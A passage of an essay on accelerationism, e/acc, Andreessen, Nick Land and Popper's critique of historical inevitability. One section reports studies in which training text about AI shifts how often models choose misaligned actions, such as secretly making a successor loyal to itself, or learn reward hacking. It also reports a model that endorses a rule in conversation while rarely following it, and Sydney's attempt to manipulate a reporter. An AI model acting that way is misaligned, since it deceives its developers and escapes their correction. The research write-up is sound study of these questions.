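The spread of the word "delves" is a smaller case that fits the virus idea better. In 2024 the word suddenly became many times more common in the abstracts of biomedical papers, because chatbots overused it and scientists were using chatbots to help them write. It spread from machines to people without doing anybody much good. But the word isn't becoming more intelligent as it spreads, and the argument that language leads to superintelligence requires something that is.

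If text is like a virus, it also seems to need its human hosts. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they trained successive models on the output of earlier ones, the text lost its rarer features and eventually turned into nonsense. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data prevents most of this damage.

Shanahan and Singler explain that the chatbots of early 2024 did nothing between messages. They would therefore easily pass Burroughs's test of silencing the inner voice for ten seconds, and by his reasoning they would, strangely, be freer of the word than any human being. More recent systems can work on a task for hours, but somebody still has to start them and can turn them off.

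### Weatherby's structural account

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German literature at New York University, argues in *Language Machines* (2025) that language models confirm much of what structuralist linguists believed about language. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure taught in the early twentieth century that a word gets its value from its differences from other words. French speakers use "mouton" for both the animal and the meat, but English speakers call the meat "mutton", so "sheep" has a narrower value than "mouton" even when both words refer to the same animal.

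A language model learns relations of this kind. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. "Sheep" will be close to "goat" in some respects and to "wool" in others. The model learns this from how people use the words, without observing any sheep.

Weatherby concludes that these systems have captured language as a part of culture, separately from the mind we usually imagine behind it. He therefore disagrees with critics who say a model's sentences have no meaning because the model has no experience of what they are about. He also disagrees with enthusiasts who treat fluent sentences as evidence of general intelligence. He criticises what he calls remainder humanism, the habit of defining human beings by whatever machines can't do yet. For example, people who based human dignity on chess needed another basis after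 a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Weatherby's account explains very well why a model can write a parody of a parking notice in the style of the Book of Job, since a style is a pattern of relations among words. But it has more trouble with the later stages of training, when models can be trained on whether the programs they write run correctly. A program crashes because of what happens when a computer runs it, not because of how it differs from other texts. The more developers train models on results like this, the less a theory of signs can explain what the models can do.

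If Weatherby is right, the last step of the argument is the weakest. Fluent language in a machine would show that language can work as a system without a mind, so it wouldn't be a sign that a superior mind is coming. A system of differences also doesn't develop toward an endpoint. English, for example, has changed a good deal since Chaucer without approaching one.

### Stories about AI in the training data

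Models that learn from culture also learn what people have written about AI, much of which is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding by the journalist Alex Reisner that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to get him to leave his wife. The columnist Ezra Klein, whom Burning Shore quotes, thought the system had predicted that Roose wanted an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

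This raises the possibility that people make AI dangerous by writing about dangerous AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a model could learn from its training text that powerful AI systems tend to turn against people, and then do the same because it is one. The paper cites a finding that models trained on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task) started to do it themselves. It suggests that developers could filter "AI doom" out of the training data, though this might make the models less capable.

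Shanahan and Singler describe a more hopeful version, which they call alignment through hyperstition. People would publish stories about benevolent AI, and companies would train later models on them. Those models would then be more likely to play benevolent characters and write more such stories.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities by training four models on different text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary text. The second was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents written by other language models. AI systems behaved badly in the third model's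 extra documents and well in the fourth's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering a choice of two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers deliberately left out situations like those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' wishes.

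| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good behaviour clearly had an effect. There were about 2,800 documents for each matching question, so the 9 per cent may partly reflect preparation for those specific questions, but the models had no such preparation for the held-back ones.

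The evidence about frightening stories is weaker. Random answers would be misaligned half the time, so 51 per cent doesn't show that the model had developed a bias towards misbehaviour. The extra stories made no difference on the held-back questions. The filtered model is better evidence for the worry, because removing what people ordinarily write about AI made misaligned answers less common.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the questions with matching documents, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained only on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train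 out of a model that has been exposed to many examples of it, so frightening stories about AI could even make it safer.

The models were small and well behind the best of the time. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model, and they left out the training on checkable tasks that now accounts for much of what models can do.

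They did find that adding documents only in the last tenth of the basic training produced most of the effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes an experiment with texts about compassion, similarly warns that material may have more influence because it comes last in training. If so, the order of the training material can matter as much as the number of stories.

### How easily the effect disappears

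Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models of up to 110 billion parameters to test whether the effects of this kind of reading survive later training. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers choose crews for trading voyages. They trained one model on about 190 million tokens of documents in which the dispatchers follow a charter that favours qualified crews that have had little work that year. They trained another on about the same amount of text in which the dispatchers hire the cheapest crew.

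The researchers then trained both models on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew, so the samples did not show which principle the dispatcher was following. The models' earlier reading determined which principle they adopted. In tests where the two principles conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

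But this depended on the examples leaving the motive open. The researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2 per cent, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13 per cent of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of reading. In conversation, though, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so talking to it would not have revealed that it now rarely followed the charter.

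Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the sample decisions carried over only partly. The largest model followed them 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that hadn't read about the charter. The rate fell when the researchers removed worked examples of those rules from the documents and left only descriptions. So a story in which an AI does something specific seems more effective than a statement that AI is good.

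Training by reward also weakened the effect. When the model answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter made it follow the charter 34 percentage points more often after training on sample decisions, but only about 8 points more often after training by reward. When the model could write out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

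Most of these results come from one invented world and one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that the leading companies have better methods than the public ones they used. Published results from those companies don't agree with each other. By their account, researchers at Anthropic found that similar training improved behaviour in new situations and that the effects could last through later training by reward, while researchers at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason.

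The experiments give hyperstition a mechanism that Merton's bank run didn't have. The depositors had to believe the rumour, but a story about AI can affect a model even if its author and every human reader know it is fiction. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments, so somebody is already trying to use the idea deliberately.

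Developers can use hyperstition deliberately, which is a problem for anyone who cites it as evidence that superintelligence is inevitable. They can filter out one kind of story, add another, or override both with a few hundred examples. The stories in these experiments changed which actions the models chose but did not make the models more capable. Adding stories about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on ordinary tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. A novel about a superintelligence might one day influence how a model behaves when it is asked to design its successor, but people will still have to assign that task and pay for the chips.

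## Techno-optimism and Land's readers in Silicon Valley, 2022–2026

Some of the people who pay for AI chips have read Land, or at least quote him. Most of them expect the process he described to make people rich, whereas he expected it to replace humanity. Some call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, after a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and whose members want unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI. Others prefer the broader label "techno-optimism", the view that technology driven by markets is the main source of human welfare and should advance faster.

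### The physics of effective accelerationism

A user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, some of his peers liked it and several asked what it was. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and includes many people who fear advanced AI. In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

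Two months after the launch, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) gave the movement a theory. It starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how matter behaves when it is continually supplied with energy. Such matter passes through many arrangements. When it reaches one that absorbs a lot of energy and releases it as heat, it can't easily go back, because the released heat would have to return to it. So arrangements that absorb energy well can accumulate without anybody designing them. England calls this dissipative adaptation and thinks it may help explain how life began.

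The mathematics behind this includes a result by the chemist Gavin Crooks, which compares a change with the same change running backwards. If molecules follow some path and give off heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T*, the forward path is more likely than its reverse by a factor of

*e*^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *k* is a constant and *kT* is roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the factor is about 22,000. This is why eggs break but don't reassemble.

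Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, or roughly disorder. But their conclusion compares one future with another, which Crooks's formula doesn't do. Futures can also differ in how easy they are to reach, and England's comparison of outcomes has a separate term for this. A stack of firewood would give off a lot of heat if it burned, but it can sit for fifty years if nobody lights it.

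The step from dissipation to intelligence is weaker still. A 1.4-kilogram human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 14 watts per kilogram. A kilogram of dry wood that burns in an hour gives off more than 4,000. If the fastest dissipation were always favoured, fires would be favoured over brains. Jezos and bayeslord could answer that a fire goes out when it runs out of fuel, while an intelligent animal looks for more and a civilisation drills for oil. That is true and close to what they write about intelligence, but it is a point about survival that biologists would accept without any thermodynamics. It also has exceptions, such as the sea squirt, which absorbs most of its own brain.

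They move from animals to "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which also compete for resources, and conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In a footnote, they credit Land with emphasising this idea. They then argue that regulators should leave the system alone, based partly on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it.

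The theorem is easy to apply to companies. Suppose half of a country's capital is in firms that grow by 10 per cent a year and half is in firms that don't grow. The average growth rate is 5 per cent. A year later the growing firms have a larger share of the capital, so the average is 5.24 per cent. If the two kinds of firm had grown by 6 and 4 per cent instead, the average would have risen only to 5.01 per cent. So variety does speed up selection, and a rule that makes every firm behave alike will slow it down.

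But fitness in this example means only growth, so a cigarette company can be very fit. The argument also assumes that failures stay small. If a restaurant poisons its customers, it will close, and the other restaurants will carry on and may become more careful. If a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory, everybody has to live with the consequences. Jezos and bayeslord are right that regulators have crude models of a complicated system, but so do the people who release a new technology into it. I think this is a reason to prefer experiments that do little harm if they fail, and some regulation exists to limit that harm.

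### Following the "will of the universe"

Jezos and bayeslord turn the theory into advice when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". David Hume described this mistake in 1740, when he complained that writers on morality kept moving from what is to what ought to be without explaining how.

A reader who commented under the notes illustrated the objection with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines. He tells her that the universe wills the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body to return to the ecosystem, and he explains nitrogen mineralisation instead of treating her. His ecology may be correct, but it is no reason to refuse treatment.

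Jezos and bayeslord could say that the doctor has picked the wrong tendency, because nature also produces creatures that fight off disease. But both tendencies are natural, so they would need some other reason to follow one and resist the other.

A change of wording makes the argument look better than it is. The notes first say that the universe favours turning free energy into "more entropy", but when they discuss the universe's will, they describe civilisations turning free energy into "utility". Few people want more entropy for its own sake, while nearly everyone wants more of what is useful or good. No theorem in physics mentions utility in that sense, so the notes have added that value to the physics.

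Some defenders of e/acc reply that fighting the universe is pointless. But entropy will increase whether or not a parliament permits a data centre, so a parliament that refuses isn't fighting the second law of thermodynamics. If physics had settled the matter, the process wouldn't need a movement to help it, yet Jezos and bayeslord list helping it among their goals.

They would do better to drop the appeal to the universe and say that intelligence and consciousness are good, that more of them would be better, and that competition is the way to get more. That is a moral view, and people can debate it like any other. They accept that, on this view, the beneficiaries needn't be human. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect machines to carry intelligence to the stars. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" machines, which would be highly intelligent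 but not conscious, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, and the best chess programs beat every human player without showing any sign of consciousness. If this claim is wrong, their policy could end up replacing conscious beings with machines that experience nothing.

Not everyone in the movement wants to go that far. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, described himself as a moderate Democrat and said that e/acc people care about "creating as much human abundance as possible". Xenogothic, a blogger from an earlier wave of accelerationism, wrote in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that this was very entertaining, having long suspected that e/acc was accelerationism for centrists. The Palladium essay describes two kinds of accelerationists, based on their answers to questions about human extinction. The optimists said that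 technology had always been good for people and seemed incurious about why. The others, whom the essay calls honest extinctionists, thought that machines would replace people and that one might as well speed it up.

In practice, both kinds tend to treat growth as the test of whether something is worth paying for. Mother Jones quotes Jezos's opinion that people who give to charity waste their money, because a corporation can sustain itself and grow and a charity can't. But charity can also lead to self-sustaining growth, as when a donated mosquito net saves a child's life.

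### Andreessen's techno-capital machine

Marc Andreessen helped write the first popular web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in dozens of AI companies. In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023), in which he wrote that combining technology and markets produces "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine", which he described as an engine of endless growth and abundance. The manifesto does not mention that Land expected nothing human to survive this machine.

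Andreessen's techno-capital machine is a positive feedback loop. Specialisation and invention make goods cheaper, buyers spend the money they save on other things, and entrepreneurs employ more people and machines to supply those things. Andreessen says the loop has been running for hundreds of years and never ends. He insists that it isn't beyond human control and that the "techno-capital machine works for us."

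A good deal of historical evidence supports Andreessen. Around 1800, more than two in five of the world's children died before they were five, and now fewer than one in twenty-five do. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value of what they invent, with the rest going to others, and infers that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, and an average can hide harmful inventions. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run better but damaged the brains of several generations of children.

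Whether the machine will go on working for people depends mainly on wages. Andreessen argues that comparative advantage, a principle from David Ricardo, guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology". The principle itself is correct. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or bake 100 loaves, while a worker can write 1 report or bake 10 loaves. The machine is better at both, but it gives up a whole report for each loaf it bakes, while the worker gives up only a tenth of one. So the two produce more together if she bakes while the machine writes.

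It doesn't determine what she will earn, though. If the machine costs £1 an hour to run and there are plenty of them, bread can't cost much more than 1p a loaf, so an hour of her baking is worth about 10p. That still buys ten loaves, but it won't pay her rent, because the price of land depends on what the machines' owners will offer for it. Horses and mules had a comparative advantage in something too, but their number on American farms fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because the work of most of them was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

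Andreessen says that 300 years of history prove that technology raises wages. It has raised them over the whole period, but the gains can take a lifetime to arrive. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by nearly half between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by about an eighth. Unlike the horses that machines replaced, people can vote themselves a share of what machines produce. Andreessen says he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system, but he rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals". If wages did collapse, a payment like that would be the most obvious way to give people a share of what machines produce.

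Thermodynamics limits how far Andreessen's plans for energy could go on earth, even though his manifesto lists Jezos, who bases his own case for growth on thermodynamics, among its "patron saints". Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each, counting all fuels, so 8 billion people would use 80 terawatts, and a thousand times that is 80,000. Nearly all of it would end up as heat. The earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so this would add two thirds as much again, and the planet would warm by more than 30 degrees even if every power station were nuclear. The spiral of growth therefore can't continue "forever" on this planet, and most of the energy would have to be used elsewhere, though Andreessen does expect people to settle other planets.

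Andreessen mentions regulation only as regulatory capture, which is on his list of enemies (Fortune, 2023). The list also includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle. He writes that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder". People do die when a useful drug is delayed, but they also die when a harmful one is released, which is why drug companies have to run trials. Andreessen gives no reason to count only the deaths from delay.

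### Kurzweil's law

Andreessen defines accelerationism as deliberately propelling technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". If people have to ensure its fulfillment, this law seems to differ from a physical law such as gravity, which holds whatever people do.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in a 2001 essay that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of tools to make the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Measured in years of progress at the rate of 2000, the first decade of this century would then contain 20, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Kurzweil told his readers to expect about 20,000 years of progress in a century. He admitted that any single technology levels off, but argued that another then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This is much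 the same as Land's long-range runaway, except that Kurzweil expects people will merge with their machines at a Singularity in 2045 and will be glad they did.

The doubling is hard to check because nobody has measured a year of progress. Computing power per dollar has grown roughly as Kurzweil describes for about a century. But the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, one measure of progress in medicine, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Even in computing, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because companies hired more researchers. So Kurzweil's law partly describes research budgets, and in that case Andreessen is right that it needs people to fulfil it.

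E/acc may owe more to the optimism of the extropians than to Land. These Californian enthusiasts discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and space settlement on mailing lists in the 1990s. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a sympathiser who remembers those lists, describes e/acc as covering all the same subjects, with AI as the main focus for now.

### Whether the optimists misread Land or improved on him

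By this point three quite different views are using much the same vocabulary.

| | Land | E/acc | Andreessen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What drives the process? | Capital that grows for its own sake | Thermodynamics, through evolution and markets | Free markets, invention and deliberate effort |
| Who benefits? | Intelligence, with people as a temporary host | Conscious life, human or not, though some members say people | Everyone who buys goods and services |
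| How certain is it? | Nobody can stop it | Nature favours it, but regulators can slow it | It has run for centuries and will continue if people protect it |
| What should people do? | Nothing, since they can't steer it | Let markets experiment, and build minds that don't need bodies | Build, and argue with anyone who wants to slow down |

In an *Aeon* essay, Vincent Lê says that techno-optimists and white supremacist terrorists "both have it wrong". Both groups expect acceleration to deliver what some humans want, whereas Land, as Lê reads him, was attacking human self-importance.

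Lê is right about the distance between Land and Andreessen. Land wrote in 2017 that the "auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is", which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's picture of an engine that serves its customers. But "misread" may be the wrong word, because Andreessen could understand Land and still disagree with him about where capitalism leads. Land also didn't coin the term "accelerationism", so he has no special claim to decide what it means.

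The techno-optimists arguably also improved the theory. Land has trouble saying what makes any change an improvement, as Negarestani pointed out. Andreessen names higher real incomes, lower prices and longer lives, all of which people can check. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is "open, not predetermined", so it makes sense for him to urge people to act. He is sometimes right about the harm excessive caution does. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, yet Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 while it was still burning coal. The New Atlantis calls accelerationism an overdue corrective to years of gloom, and I think that's fair on nuclear power.

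They left out Land's most awkward question, which is why a system that has used people should go on serving them once it no longer needs them. Andreessen answers that people "will always be the masters of technology", but this is only a forecast, supported by the history of machines that needed human operators, designers and customers. The extinctionists in Palladium's essay explain that history by saying that people benefited from technology because they had a monopoly on intelligence. If so, two centuries of rising living standards are weak evidence of what will happen after the monopoly ends.

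### Choosing what to accelerate

Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, by the economist Noah Smith, separates the belief that technology will keep advancing from the belief that it will do good, which Andreessen conflates. Someone could think progress is inevitable but harmful without the right policies. Smith holds both beliefs with reservations and calls himself an active rather than a passive optimist about each.

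Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism" six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has mostly been very good for people and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it might become a new kind of mind that outdoes ours. He proposed "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It calls for speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and being more careful about the others. His examples of protective technologies include vaccines, better ventilation, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

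Ventilation shows how this could work. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, 100 cases grow to about 5,800 after ten rounds of infection. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 40 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others, and 100 cases fall to about 35. The cleaner air turns positive feedback into negative feedback without anyone needing to know in advance which virus is coming or who made it.

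Software is harder to sort into defence and attack. A program that finds security flaws helps a company repair them and a criminal exploit them. The company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, but hospitals often run software that nobody has updated for years. A general-purpose AI is even harder to classify, because it will do whatever its user asks within the limits its developers can enforce.

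Buterin seems to have felt this difficulty. In January 2025 he suggested that if liability laws weren't enough, governments might need a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if international bodies signed a permission every week. His proposal is far from e/acc, whose founders think top-down control of a complex system is practically impossible. It is closer to the left accelerationists, who wanted to steer technology, but unlike them he can name the people who would do the steering, because very few factories make the most advanced chips.

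### Land in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's audience that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and claimed that some AI developers were trying to conjure demons. Land was then in his sixties and mostly known to people who spent a lot of time online. About a week later, the American political magazine Compact asked him whether he really had that much influence. He said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry.

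Land was pleased with the technology. He told Compact that AI had reached "a sort of eschatological moment of triumphant liberal technology", because developers train a language model rather than program it and nobody knows what is going on inside. He had favoured such systems since 1994. He also called them decentralised, but that is true only of the inside of the model. A handful of companies own the data centres, choose the training text and decide when to switch a model off.

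Some of Land's other predictions had gone less well. In 1995 he told the Guardian that a major upheaval was coming in 1996. He spent the early 2010s advising right-wing readers to abandon politics, but people much like them later got close to power by winning an election. He told Compact that Donald Trump's return had put him in "back to the drawing board mode" and that he couldn't claim it as a vindication.

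Later that month, in an interview with the journalist Monica Sobchak titled *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he said that even cautious people now expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, around 2027. He still doesn't share his admirers' cheerfulness. "The acceleration isn't progress," he said. "It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." Jezos and bayeslord also think the process produces entropy, but they consider that a good thing. Land added that optimism and pessimism don't apply, and that the only choice left is to cooperate with what is happening instead of resisting it. This is slightly more favorable to the process than his earlier "do nothing," but if cooperating makes no difference, it's hard to see what harm resisting could do.

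In February 2026 Wolf Tivy, the founder of Palladium, gave a party for Nick Land at a mansion in San Francisco. The invitation called it a "Nick Land Acknowledgement", a joke about the statements that some institutions make about indigenous land. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* says its reporter heard that the mansion belonged to David Holz, who runs the image-generating company Midjourney. The guests included the musician Grimes, the podcaster Justin Murphy and Max Novendstern, who founded the cryptocurrency Worldcoin with Sam Altman. Land took questions about Gnostic Calvinism, simulation theory and cosmic despair.

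Curtis Yarvin then joined Land on stage. They had never met before, though people have linked their names since "The Dark Enlightenment". Yarvin did most of the talking. Land said he would still love to see the world break up into tiny states that experiment with government, but that nobody expected it soon. Outside, Murphy told VICE, "We've done everything," and couldn't understand why both men were so gloomy when their side had AI, crypto and power.

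### How much influence he has had

There is good evidence that some influential people know Land's work and like to be seen knowing it. The founders of e/acc credited him in a footnote in 2022. Andreessen borrowed his term in 2023 and included him in a list of patron saints, along with Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt. In October 2025 Andreessen's firm released a podcast episode subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?", in which its partners discuss him with a colleague from the crypto team (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring the Situation #3*). By then they may have been responding to news coverage of Land.

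There is much less evidence for the larger claims about Land's influence. Tablet magazine called him "the most important name in Silicon Valley you've never heard of", according to Spike Art Magazine, and a New Yorker headline called him the Valley's favourite doomsaying philosopher. VICE's reporter writes that his ideas have started to influence the policies of the most powerful people on earth, but names no policy. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) finds that Musk's ideas have a lot in common with Land's, but Musk could hold them without ever having read Land. A party shows that people wanted to meet Land, though Grimes probably drew some of the crowd.

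Showing a stronger influence would require finding a decision, such as an investment, a product or a law, that would have gone differently without Land. Nobody seems to have found one. Andreessen argued in 2011 that software was eating the world, and his firm's shares in dozens of AI companies are reason enough for him to dislike regulation. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses. That is too harsh on effective altruists, some of whom have given away a large part of their income, but it fits the evidence about Land fairly well.

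Land told Compact that Flynn and Carlson imagine he had a wacky idea that then spread to Silicon Valley, when really "that stuff is coming back to us" from the future. On this account, a future machine inspired him and the engineers separately, so it wouldn't matter if none of them had ever heard of him. But a common cause in the past would explain the similarity between their ideas just as well. Land took much of his imagery in the 1990s from William Gibson's novels and the *Terminator* films, and many engineers grew up on them too.

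## Is inevitability a forecast or a philosophical truth?

People who call superintelligence inevitable may be making a very confident forecast, which disappointing research results could weaken. Or they may mean that anyone who properly understands capital or technology can see that it has to come, in which case no new evidence could weaken the claim. Accelerationists tend to start with evidence, such as the growth of computing power, and end with something that sounds like a law of history. To justify that step, they need a reason why growth that has continued so far must go on.

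### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this step in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. By "historicism" he meant the belief that history develops towards a fixed end according to laws that people can discover. He dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

Popper thought historicists had misunderstood how scientists predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies that Y will take place. Scientists mostly make conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because they know the laws of motion and because the solar system, unlike the world economy, repeats itself and is largely isolated from outside interference.

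He also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to about two thousand years of population estimates. Growth had sped up as the population rose, and their formula reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The positive feedback had been real, but it depended on how many children people had. Growth began to slow about ten years later, and the date passed with roughly 8.3 billion people alive.

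*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an even older case. (This Mark Fisher teaches government at Georgetown University and isn't the one who belonged to the Warwick group.) In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

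People who expect trends to flatten make mistakes too. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted a logistic curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92 per cent.

It is hard to tell in advance who is right, because a logistic curve looks exponential at first. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit, while another starts the same way but levels off at 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, after eight years at 256 and 204, and after ten at 1,024 and 506. Someone whose measurements could be wrong by 20 per cent would have trouble telling them apart until the eighth year, about two years before the limited one reaches half that level.

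Popper gave another reason why the history of the world can't supply a law. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he says that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists can predict this because people have watched other caterpillars. We have no similar basis for predicting that our economy will produce a superintelligence, because nobody has observed the economies of other planets.

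An accelerationist could answer that history contains many smaller cases, such as hundreds of industries in which firms mechanised because their rivals did. These cases support a useful generalisation, but it applies only where there are rivals and nobody binds them all to the same rule.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Popper also had a more ambitious argument, and the blog ayjay reproduces his own summary of it. The part that matters here has three steps:

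1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is plausible because predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. Anyone who could have written down Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity in 1900 would have discovered it in 1900. Likewise, if superintelligence depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, a person who could say what they are would already have them.

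But people can often predict that someone will learn something without knowing what it will be. An astronomer in 1900 could sensibly have bet that somebody would explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit within fifty years. Chip companies planned for decades on making their circuits denser before they knew how. So Popper's second step is true of the content of discoveries but too strong if it also covers their rough pace. His argument rules out a proof that superintelligence is coming, but someone could still have good grounds for betting on it. Nor does the argument support people who are sure that superintelligence will never come, because they can't foresee the discoveries that might prove them wrong.

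Defenders of Marx also reply to Popper that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable, a reply that Mises Wire mentions but sets aside. Accelerationists could say the same about capital and machine intelligence. That would make their view much easier to defend, but they would have to give up the claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

Fisher and Severini find the same choice among people who expect AI to transform society. They call Vinge a strong transformationalist because he thought the outcome certain. In 1983 he wrote that the process leading to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". He was right that a forecaster doesn't need to know the method, but someone who doesn't know it can't be certain that one exists. Bostrom, whom they call a weak transformationalist, wrote in 2009 that the outcome depends on present trends continuing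 and on superintelligence being technically possible. He thought both conditions were likely but that no one could guarantee them in advance.

### A purpose behind the trend

Someone who believes history has a goal can call an outcome inevitable without citing a law. Kurzweil comes close to this. Fisher and Severini quote him describing the spread of order through the universe as the "purpose" of technological change, and the Singularity as our "destiny". They find a less obvious version in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In their view, he avoids giving the universe a purpose only by treating "technology" as a single thing with a fate of its own.

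An essay in Compact makes a similar charge against Land. It describes accelerationism as a recent form of historical determinism with a hidden teleology, the idea that history has a preset goal that vindicates everything leading up to it. The essay contrasts this with Freud's death drive, which it describes as endless procrastination that keeps missing its final point. It calls accelerationism "far too optimistic" because even a horrifying end is still an end.

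Land would reject the word "teleology", as he did in the 1990s, but the charge is partly right. Without a goal, his story contains growth and the destruction of old institutions, but no reason to think they end in superintelligence. The essay offers another story that fits the same facts, in which capitalism behaves like Freud's drive and keeps growing and breaking things up without reaching an endpoint. It doesn't show that this story is true, though Land's own thresholds in "Meltdown" follow the same pattern, getting closer and closer to 2012 without reaching it. The idea that the ending vindicates what came before is open to Negarestani's objection that surviving a contest is different from deserving to win it.

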